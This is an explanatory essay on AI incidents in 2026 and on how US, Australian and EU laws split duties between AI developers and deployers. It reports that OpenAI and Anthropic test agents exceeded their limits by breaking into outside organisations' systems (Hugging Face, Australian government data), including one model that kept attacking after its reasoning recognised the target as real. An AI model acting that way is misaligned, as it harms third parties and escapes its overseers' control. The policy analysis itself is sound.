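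These allegations are untested. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, and its notices to affected organisations. He has a point about the choice of defendant. Bonta said in September that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but the November suit names only OpenAI.

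Bonta also had unusual leverage over OpenAI because the company had needed his approval for its corporate restructuring. When he gave it in 2025, he signed a binding agreement with OpenAI that included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' summary of Politico's reporting, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

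California is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The state could argue for a much larger count, such as one violation for each customer OpenAI misled. The court order it wants still matters more than the money, because it could put the company's test arrangements under a judge's supervision.

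This case narrows the gap that critics see in harm-based law, because California is applying such law to conduct that took place entirely inside a developer, although it could do so only after the agents had attacked someone.

### Australia's hearing and review

Australian legislators publicly questioned OpenAI within a month of the government learning of the breach. Kwon apologised at the hearing in Sydney. He said his staff had treated the breach as a technical problem and had wanted to deal with their technical counterparts, and he accepted that this wasn't good enough. The 12-member committee, which was examining AI in general, also heard from Anthropic, Microsoft and Google.

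The hearing prompted a question that nobody would otherwise have asked, and the answer added a minor detail to what OpenAI had itself reported. Aaron Violi, the opposition's technology spokesman, asked whether OpenAI had used AI to write its notice to Services Australia. Kwon thought not, but promised to check. Days later, Guardian Australia reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, and that people had checked the final text.

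The government's own inquiry was less open. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). His department ran the review with several agencies, including Services Australia, whose slow handling of the email was part of the incident, so in Bovens's terms one of the actors was helping the forum reach its judgement.

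OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences in Australia. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. The federal police told parliament they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese called the hack minor.

Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". The review asked officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which could make a company criminally liable if its model caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable precautions. The offence would require harm to have occurred, as harm framing does, but the developer would have a duty to prevent it whether or not it had released the model.

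Albanese also plans a regulator to oversee safety controls during both development and deployment, with legislation in 2027. The recommendations are still proposals. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, developers could still choose whether to report a breach when OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to do so.

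### Failures in running the tests

Capability thresholds didn't cover these incidents any better than rules on use did. In the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, the testing that thresholds depend on was itself dangerous, and the damage happened before it ended. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, but the company raised the possibility that Astra was at that level only on 7 August, more than three weeks after the attack.

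Anthropic listed mundane measures that would have helped: checking every internet connection before the tests began, monitoring records as they came in, and reading the logs more thoroughly afterwards. None of these depends on predicting what a future model might do. The models used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, so even a thorough assessment of their most advanced abilities could have missed the problem. An auditor who examined the contract with Irregular and tested the network connection would have had a better chance of finding it.

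Capability-centred framing didn't necessarily cause these failures, since companies in many industries misunderstand their contractors and neglect their logs. But the critics are right that a scheme built around models' abilities gives nobody a reason to check for these problems, and in these incidents the neglect did more damage than any unmeasured ability.

Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", rather than blaming Irregular. This is in keeping with a blameless review, in which investigators look for causes without assigning fault. Engineers have good reason to work this way, because people speak more freely when they don't expect punishment. But the victims need to know who owes them an explanation or a payment, and an internal review isn't designed to settle that.

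The models also behaved differently. Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four runs after its recorded reasoning had identified the target as real, while a newer research model stopped in a similar situation. Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, but is somewhat encouraged by the newer model's behaviour. It also classes the breaches as closer to an operational failure than a failure to make its models behave as intended. That may be correct, but it also suits a company that sells those models. In July, Anthropic was discussing a review by METR that could test this classification.

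The incidents also weaken one part of the case against capability framing. Critics can no longer claim that AI's ability to break into real organisations without human direction is unproven. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Who counts the incidents

OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported 27 such incidents when the state sued. The larger number counts losses of control, not successful attacks, and some of those losses may have harmed nobody. California says OpenAI has refused to provide the details, and without them outsiders can't tell whether a given loss was harmless or a break-in.

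Anthropic's figures give a rough rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But Anthropic counted only runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and it searched for one kind of misconduct. Its later search for intrusions into Australian government systems covered hundreds of millions of records and found none, according to Dave Orr, who is responsible for its safeguards. Neither result gives an industry-wide rate, because other developers use different tests, keep different records and may not have looked.

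After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler said that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. The later cases come mostly from OpenAI and don't show how common such breaches are elsewhere.

The known damage was small. It involved five datasets, some credentials, several hundred database rows and a set of non-public health statistics, and much of this information comes from the companies whose agents were responsible. None of it approaches what OpenAI's framework counts as severe harm. The incidents show that agents can harm third parties before release, but a catastrophe would require much more than these agents did, and its probability can't be estimated from these cases.

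According to Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, OpenAI announced on the day of the lawsuit that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. If OpenAI lets the evaluators publish their findings, they could provide the first regular count of incidents that doesn't come from the company itself.

The publicity also adds to developers' incentive not to look for such incidents. OpenAI searched its records, admitted much of what it found and then faced a lawsuit based partly on its own disclosures. Australia's planned rules may weaken that incentive, since companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties.

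## How statutes divide duties between developers and deployers

Several American states and the European Union have already passed laws that specify which companies have duties for AI, while Australia does not plan to legislate until 2027. The laws differ most in their trigger, the fact that brings a company under them. A *model-based* law depends on a property of the model, usually the amount of computation used to train it. A *use-based* law depends on what the AI is used for. An *entity-based* law covers companies above a certain size, whatever they are building.

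### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the best-known American model-based bill, never became law. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) and cost more than $100 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical or biological weapons. The term also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from attacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes committed by a poorly supervised AI system.

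Most of the developer's duties would have begun before training. By then it would have needed protection against theft of the model, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and "reasonable evaluation", the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have gone ahead if the risk was unreasonable. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had duties, such as finding out whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

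The attorney general would have enforced the bill. If a violation harmed people or property, the fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model at the bill's $100 million minimum, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. Injured people could not have sued a developer under the bill, but they would have kept their rights under other laws.

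It would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve yearly updates to the compute threshold. Five seats were for specialists in open-source software, the AI industry, weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, and two were for academics. The state senate's rules committee could fill the other two with people of its choice. The board would have been the kind of outside forum that OpenAI's Astra decision lacked, but no seat was reserved for the people AI systems affect.

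Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the largest ones, so a law about the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, took part in critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

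Newsom's second objection is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on the setting in which a model is used. But in the same letter he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and the main complaint against harm framing is that it delays action until harm occurs. The two positions are hard to combine in one legal trigger, because a model that nobody outside the company uses has no setting to assess.

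### Texas and Colorado retreat from use-based duties

Ball and Ramakrishnan treat Texas's HB 1709 as the leading example of a use-based bill, and report that legislators proposed the same basic framework in at least a dozen states. The bill was a form of civil rights law that would have required larger corporate users, as well as developers, to write risk plans and impact assessments. They feared that even an employer who used a language model to draft a job description might need an assessment.

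Texas dropped that bill and in 2025 passed a much narrower one, HB 149, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone don't prove intent. Only the attorney general can enforce it. A supermarket that didn't know its hiring tool marked down career gaps had no such intent, so the law doesn't help the rejected applicant. The supermarket might have learned what the tool was doing from the impact assessment in the abandoned bill.

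Colorado went further than Texas, then also pulled back. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to take steps to prevent discrimination by systems that made, or were a substantial factor in, decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. The state postponed the Act from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, so the original never took effect (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, 2026).

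The replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. Compulsory risk programmes and annual impact assessments have gone too, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026). What remains is mostly a right to know. From 1 January 2027, under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the rejected applicant's case would go like this:

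1. Before it scores anyone, the supermarket posts a clear notice that it uses such software.
2. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it explains the decision in plain language, including the part the software played.
3. If she asks, it names the product and its developer and describes the kinds of personal data involved, as far as the developer has supplied that information.
4. She can have factual errors corrected and ask for a trained person to reconsider the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

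The applicant can't demand a different score, because the right to correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores. The supermarket must fix a wrong employment date, but it need not change a low score given for a real career gap.

The attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The law creates no new right to sue, but it clarifies how courts assign fault in existing discrimination cases, according to BillTrack50 (2026). It also voids contracts that make one company cover another's liability for the other's own discriminatory acts, so a software firm cannot use a contract to make the supermarket pay for the firm's discrimination.

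A software firm that supplies an AI tool to a supermarket must tell it about the tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. The laboratory that built the underlying model probably has no duties, because the law exempts a company whose component ends up in such a tool without its "actual knowledge". This exemption resembles the reasoning of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed. It is fair to a volunteer whose code could be used anywhere, but it also gives a large laboratory a reason not to ask its customers what they are building.

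### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative would base coverage on a company's spending rather than on its model or how the model is used. Their sample clause applies to a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and say legislators could count spending on computing power instead. Duties would begin once the budget exceeded the threshold, possibly before the company had trained a powerful model. Their paper is about who should be covered, so it leaves open who would enforce the duties and whether an injured person could rely on them.

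Ball and Ramakrishnan compare two existing kinds of regulation. American drug law regulates each drug, because development is slow and a manufacturer's later actions seldom make a finished pill riskier. Much financial regulation applies to the firm, since a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They think AI developers are more like banks. A developer might let a foreign state steal a training method, fail to vet a saboteur, or quietly abolish a committee meant to prevent both, and no rule about models would cover any of this.

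The incidents of 2026 support the case for laws triggered by a company's size. Anthropic's misunderstanding with its testing contractor about an internet connection was an organisational failure, and such a law could have required somebody to check.

A spending test also avoids disputes about how to count computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computing power it used to generate artificial training data, and whether it should count repeated computation twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. They also ask whether a small model should be covered if a covered model produced its design. States could answer these questions differently.

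Newsom's worry about small, specialised models applies at least as strongly to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which would miss a dangerous model from any company with a modest budget. They see sparing start-ups as an advantage, and they don't want entity-based rules to be the only ones. Their proposal also leaves out software built for one task, such as processing insurance claims, so it would do little for people rejected by a hiring tool.

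### California, New York and Illinois

On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added an entity-based test, which reserves the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither bill takes account of the setting in which a model is used. Newsom had objected to this omission in SB 1047 but signed SB 53 anyway. The biggest change is that SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden releases that carried an unreasonable risk.

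Under SB 53, developers must explain whether and how they manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill does not prescribe standards for those disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It caps penalties at $1 million per violation, a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation involving the cheapest model it covered.

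Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

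The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does cover the period before deployment. Large developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risk from their own use of models, including the risk that models get around oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, normally every three months. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. Anthropic would have to explain a change like the one it made to its pledge in February 2026. Developers still set their own thresholds.

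The revenue test leaves a gap in this period. A company could raise billions of dollars from investors before it had any revenue. If it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements. But it would not count as a large developer, so it would need neither a framework nor regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover this company.

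New York's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers death or bodily injury from a stolen model or loss of control, and harm on a catastrophic scale. A model's deception of its developer to evade controls is reportable only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably not qualify, because they opened five datasets and injured nobody.

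SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have counted a model's unrequested behaviour, or a critical failure of its controls, as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The attorney general might therefore have received a report within 72 hours.

The public can also submit reports to the New York office, but developers' reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. From 2028, legislators will receive only anonymised totals.

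Illinois SB 315, which Governor J. B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls it a shift away from relying solely on companies' own documents. The audit requirement addresses the lack of internal audits that Stelling and colleagues found in most companies' frameworks. But if auditors measure a company against its own framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily.

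Illinois's whistleblower protections and some disclosure duties take effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). Whistleblower protection matters most before deployment, when employees may be the only people who know that something has gone wrong.

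### The European Union's two timetables

The EU AI Act combines model-based and use-based rules in one statute. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules, with fines, since August 2026.

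The use-based rules make hiring a high-risk use. The software firm has to manage risks and document its tool before selling it, and the supermarket has to put competent people in charge of oversight and tell applicants about the system. National authorities enforce these duties, and people can complain to them. But the EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the hiring duties apply, the rejected applicant has to rely mainly on equality and data protection law.

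The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model or system on the market. A developer must still notify the Commission once it knows that a general-purpose model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen during training. An experimental agent that the developer never intends to sell would probably fall outside the Act.

### Congress and preemption

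Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Much of the federal debate has been about *preemption*, the power of federal law to override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous".

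In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's 2024 Act would give way where it conflicted with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's moves so far is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC denies that the commission has the power it claims. The title of Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) indicates that Colorado's rewrite of the Act has not ended the dispute.

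Congress has concentrated on developers. A draft bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, could override all three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 23 July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers above 10²⁶ operations and sets duties that vary with their size (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

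The July version would let a cabinet secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The developer could demand a rapid hearing, at which the government would have to justify its order. Such an order could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and no outside body appears to have had that power over Astra.

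The same version would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would not affect state rules for deployers. Colorado's hiring notices would therefore be safer from the federal bill than further laws like Illinois's. On 19 November Trahan proposed keeping any state law that is more protective than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her new version would also require audits when AI systems help to build other models, and that she may proceed without Obernolte. Democrats take control of the House in January.

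Industry argues for one national standard because rules that differ between states cost small companies most. Opponents argue that a federal law could freeze the rules while the technology changes. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, criticised a proposal to stop states from acting for three years, a period Keith quotes him calling "a lifetime in AI".

### Two cases under each law

The table applies each law or proposal to the hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants and to an unreleased agent that breaks into another organisation's computers. It leaves out general law, such as the public nuisance and unfair competition law that California invokes in its suit against OpenAI.

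| Law or proposal | Hiring tool | Unreleased agent |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | **Nobody** | Developer: security, shutdown and safety protocol before training; possibly a report within 72 hours |
| HB 1709, Texas (abandoned) | Software firm and supermarket: risk plans and impact assessments | **Nobody** |
| HB 149, Texas (in force) | **Nobody**, unless someone intended to discriminate | **Nobody**, if no one intended the harm |
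| Colorado's 2024 Act (repealed) | Software firm and supermarket: prevent discrimination | **Nobody** |
| SB 26-189, Colorado (January 2027) | Software firm: documentation. Supermarket: notice, explanation, human review | **Nobody** |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | **Nobody** | Large developer: duties left open |
| SB 53, California (in force) | **Nobody** | Large developer: plan for catastrophic risk from internal use; probably no report if nobody is hurt |
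| RAISE Act, New York (January 2027) | **Nobody** | Much the same as SB 53 |
| SB 315, Illinois (2027 and 2028) | **Nobody** | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | **Nobody** | Developer: duties that vary with size, including incident reports |
| EU AI Act, model rules (enforceable since August 2026) | Laboratory: information for the software firm | Probably **nobody**, if the developer never meant to market the model |
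| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (December 2027) | Software firm and supermarket: risk management, human oversight, notice to applicants | **Nobody** |

Every American law or proposal in the table leaves at least one case uncovered, and HB 149 leaves both uncovered unless somebody acted with intent. Each side's criticism is accurate about the laws that follow the other side's approach. The state laws on frontier developers do not cover the hiring tool because their duties concern mass death and billion-dollar losses. Colorado's law does not cover an agent that steals a password because the agent is not deciding anybody's access to a job. The EU Act covers the whole supply chain for hiring, but only from late 2027, and its two sets of rules together probably still miss an agent built purely for research.

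The hacked organisation also receives less than the second column suggests. Developers owe their duties mostly to the state or the public. None of these laws clearly obliges a developer to tell another organisation that its agent has broken in, although Services Australia needed that information for 84 days. Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk rules do require companies to tell the affected individual something.

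### Whether the law bears out the critics

The European timetable seems to show that capability framing pushes present harms aside. Rules for the most powerful models are enforceable now, while protections for applicants screened by software are another year away. In the United States, three states have laws on frontier developers, but the most ambitious law on automated decisions was scrapped before it took effect.

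There is little evidence for the explanation critics would offer, that concern about dangerous models drew legislators away from deployers. Texas and Colorado both retreated from use-based duties without passing a law on frontier developers to replace them. In California, Newsom said in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous 30 days. The European Commission justified its delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The EU's rules for models also cover copyright and training data, areas where critics of capability framing had wanted developers to have duties.

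Use-based laws also draw more opposition because they cover more companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies that build frontier systems, and many of these published frameworks before any state required them. A law like Colorado's applies to any employer, lender or insurer that uses scoring software, and to the firms that sell it.

Developers and deployers both ended up with lighter duties than legislators had first proposed, mostly to publish, notify and explain. California's SB 1047 would have banned unreasonably risky releases, but SB 53 requires disclosures instead. New York cut its fines by 90 per cent. Texas replaced impact assessments with a ban on intentional discrimination, and Colorado replaced a duty to prevent discrimination with a duty to explain decisions.
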